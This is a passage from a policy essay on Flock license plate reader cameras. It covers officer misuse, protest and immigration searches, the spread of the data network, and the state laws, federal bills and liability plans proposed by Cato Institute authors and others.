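Fox dismisses audit logs as "post-facto records of violations rather than active barriers". A log can't block an improper search, but it can deter one if officers believe that someone will read it. Fox agrees with Lehman that people commit fewer crimes when they expect to get caught, and this presumably applies to police officers too.

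For years, officers had little reason to believe that misuse would be caught. The Institute for Justice found that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the dozens of stalking cases it analyzed, while most emerged after victims complained. Steffman, who ran the department responsible for detecting his misuse, continued his searches for about 13 months, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. An officer in Akron, Ohio, could still search Flock while on leave after a fatal shooting, and again while suspended. In Indianapolis, prosecutors say an officer tracked his former wife with a colleague's login, which would have logged the searches under the wrong name.

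In April 2026 Flock introduced Audit Assistance, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns such as repeated searches for one car or searches by off-duty officers. Flock said that a department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the tool flagged signs of misconduct. Audits also exposed misuse by officers in at least two other Georgia counties over the summer. But the tool is voluntary, and by early August only about a quarter of agencies had turned it on.

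Logs are more clearly useful once an investigation begins. A Flock spokesperson quoted by The Drive said that when officers misuse the system, the evidence against them "is right there in our system". An Indiana deputy faces more than 400 felony charges over more than 6,000 searches, which prosecutors could hardly have counted without a log. An officer who uses a patrol car to follow a former partner may leave no such record.

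Ulevitch went further and said that about 40 officers would have escaped punishment without Flock. This credits the company with exposing offenses that its own product made easier. An officer can search a plate in seconds instead of spending hours following someone around town and risking being seen. Some of these officers would probably have stalked someone even without Flock, as Langley said of Steffman.

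In August 2025 Bakely asked a judge for a restraining order and said that Steffman was tracking her with Flock. The judge refused because she had no evidence for her claims, although the logs contained hundreds of his searches. Logs would help victims more if victims could quickly learn who had looked up their plates.

The case codes that Flock will soon require come closer to a barrier because an officer has to enter one before searching. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told the Post that requiring a case number would "make lying harder and detection easier" in a department that cares. A dishonest officer could still copy the number of a real case or claim an emergency. According to a criminal complaint, a Wisconsin officer admitted labeling searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks. But a supervisor can check a case number against a case file, which is impossible with a search reason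 like "inv". Milwaukee's police removed most officers' access to Flock.

### Whether abuse is inevitable

Flock's chief executive, Langley, agrees with Fox that some abuse of such databases is inevitable. He told the Post that the company's job is to help departments catch it. Even if only one in 1,000 of Flock's 140,000 users ever misused the system, there would be 140 offenders.

But some abuse is inevitable in any large police database, including the vehicle registration records that police have used for decades. To argue that cities should give up the cameras because of abuse, Fox needs to show that serious abuse would continue under any workable set of rules. Most known cases come from a period when officers could give almost any reason for a search and few supervisors checked. Those cases are evidence that weak rules fail, but they can't be used to estimate how much misuse would remain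 under strict rules.

Researchers could draw a random sample of searches from departments that require case numbers and from departments that don't, then compare each search with the case file. This would catch misuse by officers who ran five searches as well as by those who ran 10,000, and it would give the first real estimate of how common misuse is. Flock and its customers already have the logs researchers would need.

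## How a private company's network spreads beyond its first purpose

An officer who uses the cameras to stalk someone is breaking the rules, but police can follow every rule and still use the cameras for something nobody mentioned when the town bought them. Unraveled Press' *Eyes on the heartland*, published in August 2025, reports that state grants for fighting retail crime paid for a vast network of plate readers in Illinois. Those cameras record a protester's car the same way they record a shoplifter's.

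### When a private service becomes state power

Libertarians would normally defend a person's freedom to photograph a public street, a company's freedom to sell cameras, and a city's freedom to sign a contract to buy them. But together these can produce a network that libertarians would oppose if the government had built it. In *The Anti-Flock Revolution*, a podcast from the libertarian Mises Institute, Bishop, McMaken and O'Keeffe asked whether such companies are meeting a demand for security or extending federal surveillance.

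Whether a private camera becomes part of state power depends largely on who decides when to search its readings. Police, unlike a company, can pull a driver over or put someone in jail. The camera therefore becomes part of state power roughly when police can use its readings whenever they like, without asking the owner each time.

A homeowners' association that keeps its camera readings to itself can choose what to share with police. After a burglary, for example, its board might look through the readings and give police a photograph of one car, or it might refuse. Flock's product removed some of that choice. An early ACLU paper found that Flock checked every plate read by a private customer's camera against the FBI's list and immediately notified police of a match. Langley said in 2020 that the company had reported just over 67,000 wanted vehicles in January. Few neighbors would mind reporting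 a stolen car, but Stanley, who studied the company for the ACLU, concluded that its business model "effectively enlists its customers" into a government surveillance network.

Suppose a hardware store buys a camera because someone keeps stealing drills, and agrees to let the local police search its license plate readings. The same agreement lets a detective look up who parked near the union hall across the road. Once the owner has agreed, the police decide what to search for, so the camera has become part of state power even though a private business owns it. The owner can end the arrangement, but may never learn what the police are using it for.

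Cavedon told the Ash Center hosts that Walmart might share its readings with local police, who might share them with the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A store with no interest in immigration could then help enforce immigration law. Cavedon was describing what the agreements could allow, and he said that even mapping them all would be hard.

A city's camera belongs to the government from the start, but joining a national network lets other governments use it too. Residents can vote out the council that bought the camera, but not a sheriff in another state who searches its data. Even within one state, it can be hard to know whom to blame. Cavedon, who lives in South Carolina, said the head of the state's transportation department had discovered that state police had a big camera network the department had never approved.

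Coin Center, a group that works on cryptocurrency policy, points out that Flock inevitably plays a role in policy decisions, such as how long to keep readings and which searches to permit. When Langley announced a new default retention period in August, he was proposing a norm for thousands of police departments. A defender of Flock could compare it to the carmakers that sell patrol cars to cities, which nobody considers part of the state, but carmakers don't help decide which other departments may drive the cars.

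The market also gives drivers little control over Flock, because most of them aren't its customers. Mises Institute's *The Flock Camera Backlash Is a Very Good Sign* (2026) finds it notable that a contractor with no direct business with the public gave way to public pressure. That description overlooks the associations and shops that buy the cameras, but it fits Flock's relationship with most people whose cars it records. Flock can also court the officials who sign its contracts. Sledge (2026), in *Flock Donations to Local Politicians' Groups Skyrocket*, reported that the company was giving more money to associations of mayors and other local officials as protests grew. A signed contract is therefore weak evidence that a city's residents wanted the cameras.

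### A protester with a bumper sticker

In their October 6 Lawfare article, Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon apply this concern to political protest. They argue that the law hasn't caught up with plate readers that can track dissenters.

The Cato Institute paper begins with a hypothetical woman named Maria, driving from her home in Dolton, Illinois, to a peaceful protest in Chicago's Grant Park against federal immigration policies. She has gone to several protests this year. Police have never arrested her, and she has chatted cordially with officers and federal agents at earlier events.

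This time, supervisors have told the agents to look for possible illegal immigrants and "anti-government agitators". Soon after Maria leaves her driveway, a plate reader photographs her red Honda Accord. The camera's software, which can recognize text, detects a bumper sticker that reads "No human being is illegal" and automatically sends an alert.

The alert in this story concerns an opinion, whereas an ordinary alert concerns a car that police already had a reason to look for. The story involves no officer with a private grudge and no misread plate, and more accurate cameras would only make Maria easier to find.

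Parts of the story are already real. Dolton's police had 16 Flock readers in September 2025, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Dolton Police Department*. An officer could also search for a "green sedan with American flag bumper sticker", an example from Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*.

The automatic alert is more speculative. Flock's hot lists contain license plates, and nobody seems to have shown that police receive alerts based on a sticker's message. But officers could get a similar result with existing features by searching for cars with the sticker after one protest and adding their plates to the department's own hot list before the next.

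A rule that requires a warrant for historical searches but not for alerts wouldn't protect Maria. At Harvard, Cavedon suggested a test that would. He said police should use the cameras in real time only in an emergency, or when "nobody would bat an eye" if they sent an officer instead. Many people would object to an officer standing on a street in Dolton and radioing ahead about drivers' political stickers.

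### What police have used the network for

Police have used Flock in connection with protests, though the evidence is of searches, not alerts about slogans. EFF analyzed search logs running to October 2025 and found hundreds of searches related to protests, including the No Kings demonstrations in June and October. The analysis covered ten months of searches across the country, according to Techdirt's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety’s ALPR Network To Surveil Protesters* (2025), which republished it on December 12. The Nation (2026) reports that more than 50 agencies, including Border Patrol, ran these searches. Tulsa's police ran at least 38, some of which corresponded to a protest against deportation raids and others to a protest in support of Mahmoud Khalil, a pro-Palestinian activist.

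Some of these officers may have been looking for a person who committed an assault at a protest, which is ordinary police work. Hundreds of searches are also a tiny share of those on a national network. But protest-related searches would be hard to count if officers typed only "inv" as the reason.

In a Kansas case closer to Maria's, police tracked an activist with Flock-style cameras after he wrote an op-ed criticizing them, according to *What DeFlock?* (Ludwig, August 19, 2026).

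Flock generally replies to its critics that decisions about privacy "belong to communities and their elected officials". A spokesperson quoted by Schlott in August added that the company supports clear legal limits, documented search purposes and audit trails. EFF did discover the protest searches through the logs, but only after police had run them.

Flock has made more specific changes in response to complaints about immigration enforcement. 404 Media obtained police data showing that departments around the country had repeatedly searched cameras in California on behalf of ICE, which experts called illegal. One California department had also run a search for an "immigration protest".

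Federal agents had their own access. A 2023 Illinois law bars sharing plate data with police who are investigating undocumented immigrants or out-of-state abortions. An audit nonetheless found that Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, had accessed Illinois data. Inkstick Media reports that Flock had allowed this. The official who announced the audit did not say that the agency was looking for immigration-related information, according to a news report quoted by Currier, who blogs about technology and ethics.

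In 2025 Flock suspended pilot programs with Customs and Border Protection and with Homeland Security Investigations. The Mises Institute article says Flock had removed all federal agencies from its nationwide search by August 2026. Flock maintains that it doesn't share data with ICE directly, but Slashdot's *Americans Are Destroying Flock Surveillance Cameras* notes that local police have reportedly shared their access with federal authorities. Closing an ICE agent's account achieves little if a local deputy will run the same search for the agent. In June 2026 the University of Michigan's science and technology policy program (STPP) found that ICE had created a national surveillance infrastructure that reaches even self-proclaimed sanctuary cities.

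In May 2025, Texas detectives searched for a woman who had had an abortion. They knew they couldn't charge her with a crime, according to The New Republic's *The Tech Company Bringing Surveillance Dystopia to Your Town*. Flock has since said that national searches about abortion or immigration status will exclude places that ban sharing data on those subjects. The New Republic points out that this works only if the officer enters a word such as "abortion" or "ICE" as the reason for the search. Requiring a case number doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the number doesn't reveal what the case is about.

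Police have also searched for people by description. 404 Media's *Flock is Tracking People, Not Just Cars* gives the example "male with tattoos". Cavedon said on August 25, 2026 that Flock had denied having such capabilities until quite recently. Engadget reports that Flock also sells AI surveillance cameras that track individuals, so some of these searches may not involve plate readers. Cavedon's name for the devices, "people readers", may therefore conflate two products, though the difference probably matters little to someone police are following.

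The ACLU describes another feature that analyzes driving patterns for signs of organized crime. The ACLU considers this a significant expansion because police can use the system to generate suspicion as well as to look up cars they already suspect. The stop of Alek Schott near San Antonio showed that an unusual driving pattern may be weak evidence of crime.

### From the border to Pawtucket

In the November 13 Free Society article, Best places the backlash against Flock in the longer history of border surveillance. The title pairs Nogales, an Arizona city on the Mexican border, with Pawtucket, Rhode Island.

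The journalist Baratta describes a militarized security system that depends on surveillance in Nogales, which forms a single urban area with the Mexican city of the same name. There is good evidence that such methods have moved inland. Bullock (2025), in *Secret Border Patrol mass surveillance network revealed*, dates the Associated Press investigation of the Border Patrol's plate readers to November 20, 2025. The ACLU of Maine responded that an agency most people associate with the border had become a nationwide intelligence service. It also blamed some state and local governments for letting federal agencies put plate readers on their highways. Tuccille (2026), in *Surveillance Tools Intended for Border Control Are Being Used Against Americans*, made a similar argument in Reason in May and added that the government was punishing citizens as well as monitoring them.

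Flock first sold cameras to gated communities and then courted the police, as Techdirt recounts. But the practice of watching large numbers of travelers to find a few suspects has spread from the border, and Flock's network makes it easier wherever federal agents can get access to a town's cameras, directly or through local police.

Best also finds some of the dissent inside law enforcement. An officer can support plate readers in general and still want to know who else is searching the department's data. The ACLU of Maine complains that Flock doesn't credit its critics with good faith, citing an email that Langley reportedly sent to police customers one December, but critics who run police departments are harder to dismiss. Sheriff Teeple, who testified to the Senate after giving up the cameras, is one example. Techdirt reported in February 2026 that police had criticized Flock for giving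 federal agencies access.

### Whether local databases will merge into a national one

In his August article for the Cato Institute, Fox predicted that "without statutory boundaries, municipal databases inevitably merge into a national monitoring matrix".

The deputy who ran the Texas abortion search could search thousands of networks with different owners as if they were a single network.

The databases merged because Flock offered an easy way to connect them and police departments accepted it, so "inevitably" is still too strong. Hinds's blog post *The Unblinking Network* describes three ways for agencies to share readings: agreements between two agencies, statewide pools and the national lookup. If 5,000 agencies could share only through separate agreements, connecting every pair would take about 12.5 million agreements, and nobody would have built a national network that way.

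Some of this spread has also been reversed, as cities have ended their contracts and Flock has removed the federal agencies from its network. But no law seems to have required the removal, so later managers could let the agencies back in.

The ACLU of South Dakota objects that Flock is connecting its plate readings to data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. It argues that police can use brokers to get around legal limits on keeping such records themselves. In 2024, the House passed a bill to ban police purchases from data brokers, but it stalled in the Senate. Flock has also announced that its plate readers will supply police with video as well as still photographs.

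Coin Center expects police eventually to feed plate readings into a system that also holds phone locations, payments and browsing histories, and that automatically flags people as possible criminals. As an early sign, it cites code that Wired found. In Tech Policy Press, Laperruque predicts that police will be able to search plate readers for any person or object, and warns that facial recognition could follow. The search for a tattooed man suggests that the prediction about people is already coming true. The combined system that Coin Center expects remains a forecast.

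Deleting readings quickly would do the most to prevent a national record, because police can't share what they no longer have. New Hampshire requires deletion after three minutes unless a plate is on a hot list, according to a presentation to the New Mexico Legislature, while Georgia allows 30 months. If every state followed New Hampshire, a national search would find very little about ordinary drivers, but alerts for stolen cars would still work.

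Bans on sharing data are less effective without enforcement. Illinois had a ban, but Customs and Border Protection still got access to the state's data. The New Mexico presentation calls for "laws, not just contracts", with meaningful penalties. Virginia agencies have failed to comply with the state's plate reader law, according to the Institute for Justice (2026).

A town that cancels its contract removes its cameras from the network, but its residents still pass cameras when they drive through the next town. Billings (2026) reported on November 4, in *Flock Cameras Face Growing Resistance at the Ballot Box*, that Americans of different political views were voting for more say over surveillance. To protect drivers beyond their own towns, these voters would need to win in many places or persuade their state legislatures.

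### Other free-market critics

Most free-market groups that have written about the cameras share Cato's concern, though Lehman of the Manhattan Institute would keep the cameras and regulate them. The critics object for different reasons.

The Mises Institute article expresses the deepest distrust of government. It argues that as cameras become harder to avoid, the government gets essentially what it would have from a GPS tracker in every car. That may become true, but the cameras recorded the nurse only five times in four days, far less often than GPS would. The article suggests that people most fear future uses, such as enforcing a stay-at-home order in another pandemic. It concludes that nobody should let the government take a power they wouldn't trust their political enemies to use. That rule is a useful warning, but it would rule out a great deal, including a police force, which many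 people wouldn't trust their enemies to control.

Reason's writers focus more on particular abuses and on whether people have agreed to the surveillance, and they have also questioned the evidence that the cameras reduce crime. In R Street Institute's *America Is Building a Surveillance State Like China's* (2026), Steven Greenhut quotes George Orwell's *1984* on people who learn to live as if always watched. Fox also compares American vendors with authoritarian states. The comparison is fair as a warning about what the technology can do, but Tempe and Cave Creek could switch their cameras off when residents objected.

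Coin Center is more worried about legal precedent. The Supreme Court rejected an early challenge to the Bank Secrecy Act, which makes banks keep and report records of their customers' transactions. In Coin Center's view, that ruling helped create the assumption that later, much broader versions of the law were also constitutional. Despite Judge Davis's warning, the same could happen if the appeals court approves Norfolk's cameras and police elsewhere rely on its decision to defend a much denser network.

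Coin Center also suggests that courts may need to rule separately on photographing cars, storing the readings, sending alerts, searching by description and tracing a car across jurisdictions. Cavedon similarly would allow emergency uses but require warrants for searches of past records. Fox is closer to the Mises Institute because he doesn't trust the government to have the network at all.

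## The limits Cato's authors favored and those they thought insufficient

Fox distrusts the whole network and wants to make the cameras too expensive and legally risky to keep, but several of the laws he asked for in August would leave much of the network in place. Cavedon, who discussed a similar list of limits in his Ash Center interview that month, expects police to keep the cameras and wants to control how they use the readings.

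None of the federal bills either of them discussed appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Some states already regulate plate readers. Connecticut had no legal limits on them until October 1, though its police had more than 1,500, according to Sullum (2026) in *Connecticut's New Restrictions on Flock Cameras*. New Hampshire has regulated them for years. Both states' laws show how some of Cato's preferred limits might work.

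### Warrants for past readings

Cavedon told the Ash Center hosts that police should need a warrant to look up where a car has been, except in an emergency. He, Bondank-Harmon and Skorup argued the same in the brief they filed for the Norfolk drivers. Fox doesn't explicitly ask for a warrant rule in his August article, though he presumably expects one to follow from enforcing the Fourth Amendment. In Schlott's article, Eddington objected to collecting the data without any sign of a crime, which a rule about searches wouldn't stop.

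Archon Fung, one of the Harvard hosts, passed on a comment from a listener who made the same point, comparing a warrant requirement for Flock searches to opening and scanning everyone's mail just in case and then getting a warrant to read the scans. Cavedon called a warrant requirement "a great theoretical win" but said judges approve many applications on flimsy evidence, without live sworn testimony from an officer. Even with a careless judge, though, the requirement would offer some protection against stalking, because an officer looking for a former partner would have to invent a case and put it in writing.

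Two bills in Congress would require warrants. Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, filed one that would make federal agencies get a warrant before using Flock data, Klibanoff reports in The Texas Tribune. It would cover immigration agents but not local police, such as the Tulsa County deputy who looked up Melissa Kyle's SUV. The broader Surveillance Accountability Act would also make local police get a warrant before conducting surveillance on Americans, according to Rep. Lauren Boebert's office in *Representatives Massie, Boebert Introduce Surveillance Accountability Act* (2026). Its sponsors named plate readers among their targets. If "surveillance" includes reading a plate, the bill has the problem Kerr described, since no judge could approve a warrant for every passing car.

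Connecticut's police still don't need a warrant to search their own state's license plate readings. The legislature's research office explains the rules in Chen (2026), *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*. An officer can enter a plate to find a missing person, a stolen car or someone with an outstanding warrant. In other cases, the data must be potentially "relevant and material" to a specific active investigation, and police must reasonably suspect that someone, not necessarily the driver, has committed the offense. Because a burglary had plainly taken place on Clinic Road, the detective could look up a week of the nurse's plate readings.

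An earlier version of the Connecticut law came closer to Cavedon's position. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Automated License Plate Reader Systems* (2026) describes a bill that would have required a warrant in some cases for readings more than seven days old. Chen's summary of the final law doesn't include this rule. The rule wouldn't have helped the nurse, because the readings the detective looked at on Sunday were no more than six days old.

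### How long to keep a reading

Cavedon proposed a 30-day limit on keeping data, with exceptions only for an "extraordinary reason". He contrasted this with South Carolina's state police, who he said had kept everything for three years.

His 30-day limit is surprisingly generous to the police. Lehman, who defends the cameras, accepts the same limit, while Connecticut allows 21 days and Flock now suggests seven. Flock's customers can ignore its suggestion, but a statute would bind them. A 30-day law would make a large difference in San Jose, which kept readings for a year, but none in a town that already deletes them after a week. Fox didn't propose a retention period, perhaps because a short one would leave the cameras in place.

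New Hampshire's rule is much stricter. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, police can keep a reading for more than three minutes only if an alert led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or identified a vehicle in a missing-person or wanted broadcast. Police there would have received Saturday's alert about the nurse's stolen car, but they would have found nothing when they searched for green wagons on Sunday.

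The statute also lets police look for vehicles near a recent crime, the use Neily described on the podcast, but in practice they have three minutes to do it. If a shopkeeper takes two minutes to report a robbery, a dispatcher has about one minute left to find the robber's car. New Hampshire has therefore given up almost all the detective work that Flock advertises, while keeping the alerts that help most with stolen cars and abductions. That seems reasonable given the weak evidence for that detective work, but a state with many unsolved shootings might choose differently.

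The rule may not last, because New Hampshire's code lists the whole section as repealed from January 1, 2027. The New Hampshire General Court's *An Act relative to the use of number plate scanning devices* (2026) would cancel the repeal, and a House committee scheduled a hearing on it for February 17 and a working session for March 3. Unless legislators passed that bill or a similar one, the rule will expire within weeks. An earlier, stricter law, the New Hampshire Revised Statutes' *Use of Automated Number Plate Scanning Devices Prohibited* (2009), banned the devices with one exception, but ending the current rule wouldn't necessarily restore it.

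### Limits on sharing

Cavedon was most skeptical of limits on data sharing. Illinois, California and several other states forbid agencies to give plate data to ICE, but he said some local police had shared it anyway. Others could share it indirectly, with an Illinois department giving data to one in Indiana, which gives it to ICE. He called the result "a leaky sieve". Fox blamed the lack of "statutory boundaries" for the merging of local databases but didn't say what the boundaries should be.

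Connecticut's law seems designed to stop the leak Cavedon described. Its agencies can share data with police in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island only if those police promise in writing not to use it for immigration enforcement or to investigate abortions and gender-affirming care that are legal in Connecticut. They must also promise to pass the data on only as Connecticut law allows. Agencies from anywhere else, including federal ones, need a warrant based on probable cause, with a narrow exception for possible terrorism matches.

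Sullum reports that the Texas abortion search also reached Connecticut's cameras. Under these rules, a Texas officer would now have to persuade a judge first. The law also bars giving other agencies real-time, bulk or automatic access except in response to a documented request about a specific case, so a national search can't automatically include Connecticut's cameras.

Enforcement is the weak point, because a New York department could break its promise and Connecticut would have to notice. If a Connecticut agency suspects misuse, it must tell the state's police standards council, which can order every department in the state to cut off the other agency's access. That penalty is serious, but out-of-state agencies had searched Connecticut's data for immigration purposes thousands of times before CT Insider reported it. Cavedon's doubts would be easier to dismiss if someone other than the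 departments regularly checked the search logs.

Oddly, Connecticut's law also protects drivers more from out-of-state police than from local police, whom they are more likely to meet. A Texas officer needs a judge's permission to see where a Hartford driver has been, while a Hartford officer needs only a relevant case.

### Federal money and federal access

In May, the FBI was preparing to spend $36 million on a nationwide plate reader program, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026). Representative Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, has introduced the Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act, which Fox supports. Fox says it would stop federal agencies from buying or using systems like Flock's, and state and local governments from spending federal money on surveillance technology. Cavedon said Congress has plenty of ways to restrict federal agencies, though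 he didn't discuss Burchett's bill.

A ban on federal access would stop ICE and the FBI from directly searching data from a town's cameras. Its effect would depend on whether it also covered searches that local deputies run at a federal agent's request.

Fox also welcomed a plan by Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, before Massie introduced it. Fox understood that it would withhold homeland security, justice and highway safety grants from places that used the cameras. The bill Massie introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in early September, the *Flock-Off Act*, seems narrower. It would ban the use of federal funds for the cameras themselves. According to the office of Rep. Burlison, the bill's co-author, the ban covers buying, installing, maintaining, operating and upgrading plate readers and biometric cameras. Police1's *Bipartisan ‘Flock-Off Act’ would block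 federal funding for ALPR systems* adds that federally funded cameras would have to be removed or shut off within 180 days, except those used for border security and tolls.

On the narrower reading, a town that pays for its cameras out of local taxes and also gets a federal grant for highway safety can keep both, but under the plan Fox described it would have to choose between them. Massie said the bill "withholds federal money from municipalities and police departments" using Flock, which sounds more like the broader plan, so the sponsors may be overstating what they wrote.

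Cavedon suggested a different use of federal money. Congress could refuse to fund any recording, or it could require safeguards from agencies that want a grant. Requiring safeguards would suit his wider approach, since a department could keep its cameras by accepting, say, a warrant rule and a 30-day limit.

Massie's bill has support from both parties. Sullum (2026) reports in *A New Bill Reflects the Bipartisan Backlash Against Flock-Enabled Mass Surveillance* that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, joined four Republicans as a cosponsor. In a YouGov survey in late August, 46 percent of Americans opposed police use of plate readers in their communities and 38 percent supported it. A year earlier, 33 percent opposed it and 45 percent supported it.

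### Hawley's bill

A week after his Senate hearing, Hawley introduced his own bill. CBS News' *Sen. Josh Hawley introduces bill aimed at stopping abuse of Flock cameras* (2026) described it on September 30 as legislation to set guardrails for Flock's cameras and other surveillance tools that use AI. That sounds closer to Cavedon's approach than to Fox's, because setting guardrails implies keeping the cameras.

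There is no clear sign that anyone at Cato has judged Hawley's bill. Fox's August article and Cavedon's interview came too early to address it, and Cato released its podcast the day before the CBS report. The later pieces were published late enough to cover it, but their headlines and summaries are about tracking dissenters, the abuse of databases and surveillance at the border, and don't mention the bill.

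### Bans and canceled contracts

Fox also approved of another federal proposal, a ban on Flock cameras from Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican. She was working on the legislation, but in August it was still a plan. An amendment to a highway bill came close to a national ban in May. Representatives Scott Perry, a Republican, and Chuy García, a Democrat, wanted to prohibit plate readers for any purpose except tolls, and EPIC joined more than 40 groups in supporting the amendment.

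As worded, the amendment would end alerts for abducted children as well as searches for protesters. Fox didn't say whether he would accept losing the alerts. Cavedon would leave the choice to each community.

Towns can get a similar result locally by ending their contracts, as Fox urged them to do. At least six Connecticut communities ended or suspended their use of plate readers between January and early October 2026. One of them, South Windsor, had started using Flock in April 2025 without telling the public. Sullum calls the state's new law "pretty weak tea" by comparison. He is right for a driver who rarely leaves South Windsor, but the law's 21-day limit may do more for someone who commutes through several towns than one town's cancellation would, because it applies in all of them.

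Flock's chief executive, Langley, also wants local officials to decide. He told The Drive that they should do their homework, involve the community and set a standard that makes sense for them. Cavedon, however, wants courts and legislatures to set a minimum that every town must meet.

### Rules Flock sets for itself

Flock's August changes shortened the default retention period and gave departments finer control over sharing, with a requirement for case codes to follow. Cavedon thought Flock's rule that officers state a purpose was too weak because it accepts purposes such as monitoring protests and investigating "suspicious activity". Fox dismissed internal audit logs and rules about justifying searches. Neither treated the company's promises as a substitute for law.

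The Institute for Justice (2026) called the package "window dressing" on the day Flock announced it. Robert Frommer, one of its lawyers, pointed out that departments still choose their own retention periods and that audits mean little when the auditors are short-staffed. His colleague Michael Soyfer noted that the word "warrant" didn't appear in the announcement.

Company rules have the advantage of speed. Flock can change a setting for thousands of agencies at once, while Connecticut's law took effect months after the governor signed it. But Flock can reverse the change just as quickly, and it earns its money from the police departments it would have to restrain. If an officer breaks a company rule, Flock can close an account, while Connecticut can decertify an officer who knowingly misuses plate data with malicious intent.

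Flock has told reporters that it supports "clear legal guardrails". It could show that support by backing a bill that turns its seven-day default into law. California legislators are already considering Senate Bill 1013, which would require training for officers, annual audits and a log of every search, Schlott reported in August.

### Fox's liability plan

Fox wants Congress to create a private right of action so that "victims of automated surveillance errors" can sue directly for damages. A driver whom police stopped at gunpoint because of a misread plate could sue Flock in federal court, and could still bring a civil rights suit against the police. Officers and cities could no longer defend a stop by saying they had trusted an unverified alert, because they had notice of the published error rates.

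The first part needs a new statute because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and is hard to apply to a company that sells software to the police. The last part concerns "good faith", which matters in both criminal and civil cases.

In a criminal trial, a court can admit evidence from an illegal stop if the police acted in good faith. In Herring v. United States (2009), officers arrested a man on a warrant that a neighboring county had withdrawn but left in its computer, and the Supreme Court allowed the evidence. Fox has to overcome that decision, but it also helps him somewhat, because the Court treated the mistake as isolated and suggested that relying on a system with known, widespread errors might be reckless. Roseville's 71 percent would be strong evidence of such errors.

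The main obstacle in a civil suit is qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless an earlier case clearly established that their conduct was illegal. Cavedon wants Congress and the courts to abolish it, because by the time a court has ruled on one technology, police have moved on to another. Fox's rule is narrower and may be easier to pass, since it wouldn't affect officers who check the plate.

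Under New Hampshire's statute, an alert alone doesn't justify a stop. Unless officers have some independent reason for suspicion, they must compare the plate on the car with the picture and confirm in some other way that the number is on a list. A federal law could adopt this definition of a proper check so that courts wouldn't have to decide case by case what counts as one.

### One misread plate

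Brandon Upchurch was arrested in Toledo after a misread plate. He settled with the arresting officer for $35,000. Under Fox's plan, he could also have sued Flock, and the city could not have defended itself by pointing to the alert.

Fox doesn't say how a court should divide the damages. Flock would argue that it tells officers to check the plate, so the officers caused the harm when they didn't. The city would reply that nobody would have stopped the truck without the false alert. A jury could blame both. Cities usually pay when their officers lose such cases, so taxpayers would cover the officers' share, and they might cover Flock's too if its contracts required cities to reimburse the company for lawsuits. Congress would have to forbid such clauses for Fox's plan to put pressure on Flock.

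Checking alerts would have cost Toledo little. If a dispatcher spent two minutes on each of Roseville's 1,427 alerts, the work would take about 48 hours and cost about $2,400 at $50 an hour. Upchurch's settlement alone was nearly 15 times that. The bigger drawback is delay, since a thief may turn off the road while an officer waits for an answer. Checking is usually worth that risk for a stolen car, but if the alert involves an abducted child, an officer could follow the car while the dispatcher checks.

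Fox's approach is harder to apply to other cases. Schneier, in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes more of the story of the journalist whom police surrounded over a borrowed Range Rover. The full stolen plate was 34 03 DTM and his was 34 10 DTM. The hot list entry was incomplete, and Flock's software missed the small 10 on his plate. If only one of these mistakes had happened, the numbers wouldn't have matched. A suit against Flock would address one cause and a suit against the Minnesota officers another. Fox's list of responsible parties covers the vendor, the places that buy the cameras and the officers who make the stop, but it doesn't clearly cover an agency in Los Angeles that entered a plate incompletely.

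Kyle Dausman would get even less from the vendor, because the mistake in his case was in Colorado's records. He would need to sue the police or whoever kept the faulty entry.

Insurers might do more than juries to change police behavior, at least in small towns. Many towns buy liability insurance or share the risk with other towns, and an insurer that has to pay claims over gunpoint stops can require a written verification rule as a condition of coverage. Big cities often pay claims from their own budgets, so no outside insurer would be pressing them to adopt one. An insurer also can't do much about an officer like the one in Gunnison, who had the correct information and ignored it.

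The sums look manageable for Flock. The Institute for Justice's database listed 279 incidents of every kind in early December. If drivers won $100,000 each for that many errors in one year, the total would be about $28 million, or roughly $230 for each of Flock's 120,000 cameras. That would give Flock a strong reason to improve its software or hold back doubtful alerts, even if that meant missing some stolen cars. It probably wouldn't make the company "economically unviable", as Fox seems to hope. Better software also wouldn't help people like Marci Bakely, whose plate the cameras had read correctly hundreds of times.

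Connecticut took a different approach to liability by letting its attorney general sue a vendor that sells plate data or shares it improperly. The attorney general must pass any damages on to the injured person, and courts can add penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. According to Chen, drivers can sue only for a court order or a declaration that someone broke the law. These provisions don't address misread plates, but the same act, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Democracy and Government Accountability* (2026), opens with a separate right to sue state and federal officers who violate someone's constitutional rights, which could cover a wrongful stop.

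### Statutes or the Fourth Amendment

Fox recommends several new laws but concludes that Flock's downfall should come through "firm enforcement of the Fourth Amendment itself" and not through legislation aimed at plate readers. If enforcing the Constitution is enough, it is unclear why he also needs the proposals from Burchett, Massie and Luna.

The best reply is that statutes are a normal way to enforce constitutional rights. People who sue the police for an illegal search usually rely on a civil rights law from 1871. Cavedon gave wiretaps as another example, telling the Ash Center hosts that the warrant requirement for them comes from Congress, not the courts. This is only partly right, because the Supreme Court ruled against warrantless recording in Katz in 1967, a year before Congress passed its detailed wiretap law. The fuller history helps Fox more than Cavedon's version does, because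 it shows Congress turning a right the Court had recognized into rules that police could follow.

This reply supports a warrant requirement and suits against the police better than it supports a ban. Judge Hill's ruling in Oklahoma threw out the results of a single month-long search but left the cameras running. If the appeals courts side with Judge Lewis of Alabama instead, Congress will have no constitutional violation to remedy, and any limits will have to come from ordinary legislation. Fox would do better to argue that the cameras are bad policy even if they are constitutional.

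### Federal law from a think tank wary of federal power

Fox calls federal legislation "essential", although Cato's scholars usually want the federal government to do less. The Cato Institute quoted that passage in a press release promoting his article.

Much of what he asks for does limit the federal government. Burchett's bill would keep federal agencies out of the network, Self's would require them to go to a judge first, and Massie's, read narrowly, would only stop the government from paying for cameras. A libertarian can support all three without giving the federal government new power over towns.

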